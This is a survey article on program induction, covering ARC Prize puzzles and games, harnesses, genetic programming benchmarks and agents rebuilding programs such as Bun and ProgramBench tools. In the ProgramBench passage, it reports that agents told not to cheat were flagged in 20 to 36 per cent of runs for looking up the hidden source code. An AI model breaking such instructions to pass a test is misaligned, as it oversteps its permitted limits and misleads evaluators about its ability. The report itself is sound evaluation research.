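ARC Prize (2025), the foundation behind the contest, named the refinement loop as the main idea of that year, and even declared that "refinement is intelligence". In a refinement loop, a system proposes an answer, finds out what is wrong with it and proposes a better one. In the falling-cells puzzle, a first program might paint the bottom row. On the second example, this program outputs a black cell in the middle row of the first column, where there should be a 4. The language model is given this error and changes the program to keep every coloured cell.

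The idea applies to more than programs. SOAR, a prize-winning system of 2025, wrote programs and trained its language model on the record of its own searches. Open-source models trained this way scored up to 52 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model, another prize winner that year, repeatedly revises a draft grid inside a small neural network without writing code. But a program is easier to correct, because running it on the example pairs shows exactly which cells are wrong.

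The foundation released the 2026 contest results on 4 December, according to the news report *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent on the private set, or about 110 of the 120 tasks, compared with 29 for the 2025 winner. Three other teams also passed 85 per cent, the target given on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page for the private set within Kaggle's limits. The foundation has retired ARC-AGI-2 from the contest and is working on ARC-AGI-4.

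Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one of the leading entries, which scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. It uses an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as a coding agent:

1. Several agents work on the same task independently, each in its own workspace.
2. Each agent writes a program for the transformation and tests it.
3. A further agent, the refiner, inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs.

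The refiner can change a program's output, so the submitted grid may not be what any single program produced. Much of the remaining work went into making the model fit on the permitted hardware. Frieder removed parts of it, stored many of its weights in three bits each and trained it to behave like the full version. One of the selected submissions also used reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the score to the combination of methods.

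Nguyen and Trinh used the same base model and reached 56.67 per cent on the same semi-private tasks. The thirty-point gap between the two entries therefore comes from training, compression and the organisation of the agents. In their own experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, they raised the score from 26.81 to 44.03 per cent, mostly by changing how they used it. The model made one long attempt at every test input before trying any a second time. After each answer it also wrote a Python program, which the system ran on the example pairs. If the program fitted the pairs, its output for the test input was usually right and made a good second attempt. The unmodified model had scored 42.4 per cent when ARC Prize tested it with no time limit, at $0.45 per task.

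They also tried to improve their models with artificial puzzles, without success. They built a language by hand, generated 12,000 rules that all behave differently and made 95,993 tasks from them. They accepted a task only if its pairs ruled out the most similar competing rules and 12 shortcuts, such as copying an example's output. Training a four-billion-parameter model on 1,920 real puzzles raised its average, but adding the artificial ones never raised it further. The artificial puzzles differed from the real ones. The output had the same shape as the input in 10 per cent of their pairs, compared with 70 per cent in ARC's public set. Networks trained on random Karel programs had suffered from a similar mismatch.

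### Small systems with little or no language model

Several researchers have asked how far a system can get without the knowledge stored in a large language model. One such system, the Tiny Recursive Model, has only about seven million parameters. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* explains how a network of this sort can learn from so few puzzles. Training includes the example pairs of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle gets its own list of adjustable numbers, which the network learns along with its weights. After training, the list and the weights are an implicit program for that puzzle. Vakde trained a network this way in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

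*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It looks for the explicit programs that best compress a task's examples, an approach that descends from Rissanen's minimum description length principle. The search is evolutionary, guided by hand-written pattern matchers that use ideas such as objects and symmetry. AlexNot returns a range of human-readable programs, weighted by plausibility.

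| System | Program | Tasks scored | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | implicit | public | 7.8% |
| Network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, 2026 | implicit | semi-private | 35.69% |
| AlexNot | explicit | public | 13.33% |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | both | semi-private | 31.53% |

A simplified version of the recursive network, described in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), has since scored 8.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 50.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The 76-million-parameter network scored far higher. Faisal reports its score from the public leaderboard. Nguyen and Trinh measured an average of 28.96 per cent there for NVARC's released model, which is about fifty times as large. Solving a third of these puzzles evidently does not require knowledge of the world or of published code.

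AlexNot's 13.33 per cent corresponds to 16 of the 120 public tasks. Each task took 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger call this "on par" with the three best private scores of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The cost comparison is striking, but the scores come from different tasks, and a designer can consult the public ones while writing pattern matchers. Case and Danger also claim that adding AlexNot to NVARC's model beats either alone. The combination scored 2.6 points above the average that Nguyen and Trinh found for NVARC's model by itself. Scores from repeated runs of identical versions of that model have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so a single run of the combination can't show whether it is better.

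### Working out the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released on 25 March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small video games. At each step an agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the agent gets no list of objects, rule sheet or stated goal.

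This is still program induction. The unknown program takes the state of the game and an action and returns the next state, so every action yields another example. The agent chooses its own experiments, as in Chan and Cotterell's method, but it can test only states it can reach, and every action counts against it. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. An agent scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

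Suppose action 1 moves a blue square up by one cell. The agent writes the rule "action 1 subtracts 1 from the square's row". On the next press, the square doesn't move because the cell above it is grey. The prediction was wrong, so the agent adds "unless the cell above is grey". Once the program predicts the game well, the agent can try thousands of sequences of moves in the program without using any actions in the real game, then play only the best one.

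Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, works this way. It divides the job into deciding which objects and variables in the grid to track and finding how each action changes them. A language model writes the second part as an executable program, tests it against the record of the game so far, uses it to plan, and revises it when an observation contradicts it. In July 2026 Schema scored 98.98 per cent on the 25 public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33 per cent on the same games without Schema. Reruns helped Schema's scores, because the team ran any game that scored below 80 again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

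Other systems built around the same models made similar gains. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, using a system that attaches a prediction to every batch of actions and checks it against the result. Tycho was the first to reach 100 per cent on the public games, on 29 July, using Claude Opus 5 and about $3,000 of computing.

The Tycho experiments also raise doubts about whether the program is necessary. *Tycho* (2026) found that two Claude models hardly used the tools for building an executable model unless the system triggered them. In twelve runs they called the builder once and received one plan. The Claude models and the other model family tested both used fewer actions when the settings made them follow a plan. An executable model therefore saved moves in these runs, though a strong model can often play without writing one. An earlier system could build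 useful programs but was unreliable in exploring, comparing alternatives and using what it had built, according to *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026).

Developers could study the public games, so hidden ones are a better test. Tufa Labs won the Kaggle contest for ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 72.56 per cent, and nobody has claimed the contest's $700,000 grand prize. Frieder's entry scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. The agents in Frieder's entry keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available when the model's working memory fills up.

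### One model, 70.3 per cent or 100

The files in Frieder's entry address a problem that even the strongest models have. Playing a game can take hundreds of actions, and the company's server handles them in many separate requests. What a model retains from one request to the next depends on the surrounding software, or harness.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, uses the model provider's features to keep the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

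| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from the semi-private games. Faisal, who reports the other three models, does not name the set of games.

A model that has worked out in its reasoning that grey cells are walls, but has not written this down, loses the discovery under the standard harness and has to make it again. Repeating the work uses extra actions and money. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,098 with the standard harness and 98.6 per cent for $17,332 with the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a case from July in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game once it could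 keep its reasoning. No leading model on the official table had solved anything beyond the first level. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize's own tests of the later model agree with it.

The standard harness lets the foundation compare companies on equal terms, and the adapter is closer to how people use these models. The adapter's drawback for program induction is that outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning, so they can't see the rule the model has settled on, as they could with a Schema program. However, GPT-6 Astra did write some notes, and ARC Prize found that it expressed the mechanics of games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves, whereas researchers used to design the small language for a new kind of problem.

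### Out of the toy stage, or a saturated format

A toy problem, as defined in the first section, has a short target program, clean examples and a language that someone fitted to it by hand. Recent solvers got their results on ARC-AGI-2 without a hand-fitted language. Icecuber depended on grid operations that its designer had chosen, whereas Nguyen and Trinh's models checked their answers with ordinary Python. The organisers kept the human-made puzzles secret and the solvers ran offline, so no solver could have looked up the answers.

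The other two marks remain, since the examples contain no errors and the rules have to be small enough for people to find. The organisers admitted a puzzle to ARC-AGI-2 only if at least two of the nine or ten people who tried it solved it within two attempts. A rule that needs several pages of code is unlikely to pass this filter. Many people find even these rules hard. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* reconstructed programs for people's wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and found that the programs were often shorter than the correct one, beyond what its method alone would produce. The best models of November 2026 scored about half on the circuits of Gou and colleagues, where the task may be to reconstruct an entire processor.

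Sceptics can also object that keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a system from remembering answers, but training can still fit it to the sort of rule that ARC's designers favour. Vakde observes that the training puzzles contain every concept that the evaluation puzzles need, and more than 8,000 teams spent 2026 tuning entries to the two contests. Some of the knowledge once built into the hand-made language may now be learned in the weights. The 76-million-parameter network supports this suspicion, since it learned only from puzzles. The general models' results are evidence against it. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4 per cent before Nguyen and Trinh trained it on anything, and training on 95,993 extra puzzles did not improve their smaller model.

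In January 2025, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* objected that every ARC task has one correct answer and calls for the simplest rule that fits, so a solver can succeed by exploiting the given representation without exploring. This fairly described ARC-AGI-1 and 2, but not ARC-AGI-3, where the agent has to collect the examples and discover the goal. GPT-6 Astra solved hidden ARC-AGI-3 games with fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, which is the best evidence that machines can now infer unfamiliar rules efficiently. But the games, like the puzzles, are small and were built so that people can solve them, and the systems that play them best need not produce an explicit program.

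## Why results stayed small, premise by premise

ARC's designers kept their puzzles and games small on purpose, so that people could solve them. Most other researchers in program induction wanted larger programs, and for decades they could not get them. The usual explanations combine into one argument:

1. A system can learn to write programs only by practising on many tasks, graded from easy to hard.
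2. Nobody can collect such tasks in bulk. Examples without a description are scarce, and random programs are unlike useful ones.
3. No programming language is both small enough to search and general enough for most tasks.
4. A nearly right program often scores no better than a wrong one, so a search has little to climb.
5. Therefore, systems improve only inside small domains that people have prepared by hand.

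The premises rule out three ways of reaching larger programs. A system might learn from experience which programs are likely, but if premises 1 and 2 are true, it can't get that experience. It might search a well-chosen language without experience, but premise 3 rules that out. Or it might start with a poor program and improve it step by step, which premise 4 rules out. If any of the three is possible, the conclusion doesn't follow.

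### Premise 1: practice on graded tasks

Many systems, including SMARTedit, Popper and genetic programming, find programs without first practising on other problems. Genetic programming is the best test of the premise, because its researchers worried early on that their problems were too easy and then tracked how many harder ones they could solve.

Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector recall that history in SIGEvolution (2026), a newsletter on evolutionary computation. In 2012, researchers in the field realised that their reliance on toy benchmarks was holding them back. Helmuth and Spector published a replacement in 2015, now called PSB1, with 29 problems from introductory programming textbooks. One is to write a program that counts the vowels in a string. The problems involve eight types of data, and the system chooses from a large, general-purpose set of instructions, including conditions and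 loops. A second suite, PSB2, followed in 2021, with 25 problems from coding websites and university courses.

A problem counts as solved in the table if at least one run succeeded. The PushGP system gets only examples, while GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on a language model, got a description in words when *Choose Your Programming Copilot* tested it.

| Suite | System | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
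| PSB1, 29 problems | PushGP, 2015 | 22 |
| PSB1 | GitHub Copilot, 2021 | 24 |
| PSB1 | all genetic programming systems to date, taken together | 26 |
| PSB2, 25 problems | PushGP, standard selection of parents | 13 |
| PSB2 | PushGP, improved selection | 17 |

*Choose Your Programming Copilot* (2021) reports that no single family of genetic programming methods had solved more than 25 of the PSB1 problems. Copilot had therefore nearly matched a decade of specialised work, though it worked from an easier kind of specification.

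These results refute the premise for solving a single problem but support it for getting better from one problem to the next. A run of PushGP learns nothing that helps the following run, and Helmuth and Spector report that current systems have trouble with larger programs. They think progress requires better ways of generating the modular, layered structure that people give to software. DreamCoder did build such layers, but only because its researchers had included tasks it could solve at the start.

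Before 2020, learning systems depended on tasks that someone had ordered by difficulty. Language models can instead learn from published code, which ranges from one-line functions to programs of a million lines, without anyone putting it in order. Learning systems still need a large supply of both easy and hard programs.

### Premise 2: tasks that nobody could harvest

Researchers who wanted thousands of tasks before 2020 usually had a computer generate them, because people had written so few. Alet, Lopez-Contreras and colleagues (2021), in *A large-scale benchmark for few-shot program induction and synthesis*, count 829 tasks in the syntax-guided synthesis competition, 1,000 in ARC and about 215 in three of DreamCoder's domains. They explain that generating tasks at random works better in a small language tuned to one application, where a reasonable share of the possible programs do something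 sensible, than in a general one. In C++, for example, sensible programs are a tiny fraction of those that compile.

Random inputs cause trouble too, because a program that uses a number as a position in a list needs one smaller than the list's length, and a random number may be too large. The networks trained on random Karel programs had already done badly on real tasks that differed from their training tasks.

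Alet and colleagues' own data set, PROGRES, is the best early objection to the premise. They took programs from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It has millions of programs, but these solve only about 5,500 different problems, and most were too complex for the methods of the time. The team therefore cut the programs into pieces:

1. Run a contestant's program line by line on the contest's own test inputs, and record the value of every relevant variable after each line.
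2. Take any stretch of code that computes one variable from others, keeping loops and conditions whole.
3. Remove lines that do not affect the result.
4. Use the recorded values as examples, ten for the system to learn from and ten held out.

One of their illustrations comes from a program that finds prime numbers. It contains the line j = max(p, ⌈n/p⌉) · p, where the brackets mean rounding up. The line finds the smallest multiple of p that is at least n and at least p². For n = 100, it gives 105 when p is 7 and 169 when p is 13. A system has to infer the rule from such numbers alone, which arose in a real computation.

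PROGRES contains more than 200,000 tasks, over a hundred times as many as the collections that people had written by hand. But the average program is only 3.3 lines long, and the team's interpreter could handle only about 60,000 of the 300,000 programs collected because it excluded features such as classes. The team tested several methods on the tasks and saw "an initial promise and a long road ahead". PROGRES avoided the hand-fitted language and invented tasks of toy problems, but kept their short programs and clean examples.

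By 2026, researchers could collect whole programs and turn them into tasks. For *ProgramBench*, Yang and colleagues needed only public code repositories that produce a runnable program. One agent compiles the program, another writes tests by running it on many inputs, and the pipeline then removes the source code. *ProgramBench* contains 200 tasks made this way, with 248,853 tests in total, and the paper points out that the same pipeline can generate training data.

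Premise 2 was therefore true in practice before 2020, although PROGRES suggests that the obstacle was partly engineering. It is now false for any published program, but it remains true of the tasks that Flash Fill was made for. Few people publish the two or three rows they type into a spreadsheet, and Hocquette and colleagues found that such examples are often poor.

### Premise 3: a language both searchable and general

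Balog and colleagues wanted DeepCoder's language to be expressive enough for real programming problems, but high-level enough that a network could predict its functions from examples. These aims conflict, and *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) describes the standard compromise of searching as narrow a set of programs as possible.

The strongest objection from that period comes from PushGP, which evolves programs in Push, a language designed for this purpose, with loops and many data types. In the tests reported in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis*, each run kept a pool of 1,000 programs for up to 1,200 generations, so it tried at most about 1.2 million programs. An exhaustive search of the five-operator arithmetic language would have to try 220 billion programs to cover expressions with seven operators. Yet PushGP solved 17 of the 25 PSB2 problems.

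However, it solved only five of those 17 in more than half of its runs, and it solved four others just once in 100 runs. It also had 200 examples per problem, far more than a person would type. With 50, it solved 14 problems. So before 2020, search could find some programs in a general language, but only for textbook exercises, and many of those took a lot of luck.

Language models are a better objection to the premise that the size of the language is the obstacle, because they write in Python and other ordinary languages. The number of programs a system has to try before it finds the right one matters more than the size of the language. Training a model on human code keeps that number low without restricting the language.

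Before 2020, researchers kept the search manageable mainly by using small languages, and each neural guide was trained for one such language. The premise that search needs a small language is now false for rules that resemble what people have already written. It still partly holds for unfamiliar rules, where a language model's probabilities are a poor guide. The agent built by Dong and colleagues could usually infer binary addition from eight examples, but not base-7 addition.

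### Premise 4: little to climb

Kant argues that programs are hard to improve gradually because each symbol has its own meaning, and there is nothing halfway between "add" and "compare". In images and sound, where deep learning had done well, the inputs vary continuously and the meaning is spread over many numbers. Gaunt and colleagues also found programs hard to improve gradually in their experiments with blended programs.

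Lexicase selection is a partial remedy used in genetic programming. Most earlier methods added up a program's errors over all the examples and favoured the programs with the lowest totals. Lexicase selection puts the examples in a random order each time it picks a parent. It keeps only the programs that do best on the first example, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one is left. A program that is excellent on a few examples can be chosen even if its total error is high.

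The earlier task with f(2, 3) = 10 and f(4, 1) = 20 shows how much this helps. Its answer, x × (x + y), combines parts of x × (1 + 1) and x + y.

| Program | Error on the first example | Error on the second | Total | Chosen by lexicase selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x × (1 + 1) | 6 | 12 | 18 | when the second example comes first |
| x + y | 5 | 15 | 20 | never |
| y × y + 1 | 0 | 18 | 18 | when the first example comes first |

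If these three were the whole pool, x × (1 + 1) would become a parent about half the time, but x + y never would, although the answer needs it too. Lexicase selection keeps more kinds of partial success, but it never selects a useful part that isn't the best on any example. A variant that uses only a random sample of the examples in each generation raised the number of PSB2 problems PushGP solved from 13 to 17, but it didn't make it possible to find larger programs.

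Two newer objections are stronger. The first is that a score discards most of what happens when a program runs. Dong and colleagues note that many programs score similarly but fail for very different reasons, so their agent also shows the language model the failed cases and error messages. People use this information to debug programs, while classical genetic programming only counts the failures.

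The other objection is that large programs can have many tests. The tasks of Yang and colleagues have a median of 770 tests each, which leaves far more room for partial success than eight examples. *ProgramBench Vetted*, the company Vetto's 50-task revision of that benchmark, argues that having so many tests makes the tasks useful for reinforcement learning, because an agent gets credit for each behaviour it reproduces.

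Yang and colleagues are more cautious about partial scores, warning that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably show how much of a program works and that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. Premise 4 was largely true before 2020 and is still true when a few examples are the only feedback. It is much weaker when there are many tests and the system can learn from how each one fails.

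### How code written from text escaped

Kant expected in 2018 that automating programming work such as debugging, translating and synthesising code would probably take several decades. Language models made much of this possible within eight years, mostly from descriptions in words. Two of the premises did not hold for these models because of their training data. A function with a comment above it is a task with its solution, and programmers had already written a vast number of these for their own purposes. The same code also supplied a general language and evidence of which programs people write in it.

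A written description of the problem also narrows the choice of program. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* measured this by giving GPT-4o the same PSB2 problems in different forms, 100 times each. Where the table mentions examples, PushGP and GPT-4o had 200 per problem.

| System | Specification | Solved at least once | Solved in more than half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushGP | examples | 17 of 25 | 5 |
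| GPT-4o | examples | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | description | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | description and examples | 18 | 14 |

With examples alone, GPT-4o was about as unreliable as genetic programming. A description of the task made it reliable on the problems it could solve. In one problem, the program has to return the middle character of a string, or the middle two if the length is even. GPT-4o succeeded in 9 of 100 attempts with 200 examples, in 34 of 100 with 50 examples, and in every attempt with only the rule in words.

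Descriptions can leave things out too. On a problem based on the game Mastermind, GPT-4o succeeded 38 times from examples, never from the description, and 80 times from both. The model had one attempt per run and could not test its program, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison between specifications remains more useful, because the model and the problems were the same throughout.

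The port of Bun shows how far a fuller specification can take current models. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, which its developers had written mainly in a language called Zig. According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. (Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns it.) The specification had three parts:

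- **The old source code.** The models translated 1,448 files one by one, and reviewers, also copies of Claude, checked that each new file behaved like the old one.
- **Written guidance.** Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to turn each Zig pattern into Rust. Claude also made a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory.
- **The test suite.** It was in a third language, TypeScript, so it could test the new version unchanged. On one platform it made 1,386,826 checks.

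Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. When they finished the first translation, none of the code worked. They fixed the errors the compiler reported, got individual commands to run, and kept working until the whole test suite passed on six platforms. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and Sumner estimates the same work would have taken three engineers a year.

The old code determined Bun's behaviour in every case, so the models did not have to infer it. The port is therefore evidence that program length is no longer the obstacle when the specification is complete and a machine can check the result, but not that anyone can infer large programs from examples.

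It also shows how much a very large set of examples can leave unspecified. After every test had passed, users still ran into 19 known errors that the old version did not have. In one case, a line of Zig checked a condition and, as a side effect, added a file to a list. The Rust line looked almost the same, but Rust skips such checks in the version that users get, so the file was never added. The version that developers use for testing worked correctly.

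### Rebuilding programs from behaviour alone

Several benchmarks of 2026 remove the source code, which brings the task back to program induction. The agent can run the original program and observe what it does, then has to write a replacement. As in the experiments of Wei and colleagues with hidden Python functions, the agent chooses its own examples, but the programs are now much larger:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent can use | Result |
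|---|---|---|---|
| CodeARC, by Wei and colleagues (2025) | 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines | ten examples and 20 queries | best model solved 53% |
| ProgramBench, by Yang and colleagues (May 2026) | 200 programs, median 8,635 lines | a copy it can run, and the documentation | no model solved any |
| ChiProgramBench, by Gou and colleagues (November 2026) | 18 circuits | a simulated circuit with unnamed pins | models passed 28.3% of tests on average |

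To solve a ProgramBench task, a program must pass every hidden test. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of nine models, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on six programs, or 3 per cent of the tasks. Some models stopped early. GPT-5.4 used an average of 16 of the 1,000 steps allowed and solved no tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 steps and also solved none, so stopping early explains only part of the failure.

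The agent is given documentation, so this is not induction from behaviour alone. Vetto describes the documentation as part of the specification, and the agent has to work out the rest by experiment. Four of the leading models spent 23 to 34 per cent of their actions running the original program.

All the programs are public, so Yang and colleagues tried to prevent the agents from copying them. The agents had no internet access and could run the original file but not read it. When four models were given internet access and told not to cheat, a panel of language-model judges flagged 20 to 36 per cent of the runs by three of them, mostly for looking up the source code. The judges often disagreed, so the exact rates are uncertain. An agent without internet access may still remember some of a famous program, so the team also required a different programming language from the original's. With that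 requirement, two Claude models did clearly worse, but all three GPT models improved.

The models in that test are several releases behind the best models of December 2026. In June, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, reported that AI can reimplement entire programs without access to their source code. The failures in May therefore did not reflect a general limit on rebuilding programs.

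The circuit results are more recent. The 28.3 per cent in the table is an average over six models, weighted towards longer tests. Adding a description of the circuit's function raised it only to 31.8 per cent. The two settings together took 648 attempts. Gou and colleagues also examined individual attempts and found errors that the agents' own tests had missed. An agent that tests its replacement only on cases it has thought of can miss errors in other cases, as can a user who checks a program on a few convenient numbers.

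Premise 5 described the field well before 2020. Flash Fill, DeepCoder and DreamCoder all worked in domains that researchers had prepared. PushGP was a partial exception because its language was general, but it was used only on textbook exercises. Agents that rebuild command-line tools and processors don't fit the premise, since nobody designs a language for each task.

Larger programs are still harder to rebuild because they have more behaviours to discover and reproduce, not because agents have to search through all programs of that length. *SWE-Recreation* (2026), in which agents rebuild real websites and mobile apps by looking at the screen and using a pointer, distinguishes three ways to fail. An agent may never discover a feature, may misread what it sees, or may understand the feature but fail to build it. Unlike a ten-line function, a large program has many behaviours that appear only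 on unusual inputs, and an agent can copy them only if it thinks to try those inputs or remembers the behaviours from elsewhere. All nine models in Yang and colleagues' test had difficulty with roughly the same programs. They did best on small command-line utilities, such as a tool for searching lists, and worst on systems such as FFmpeg, which converts audio and video.
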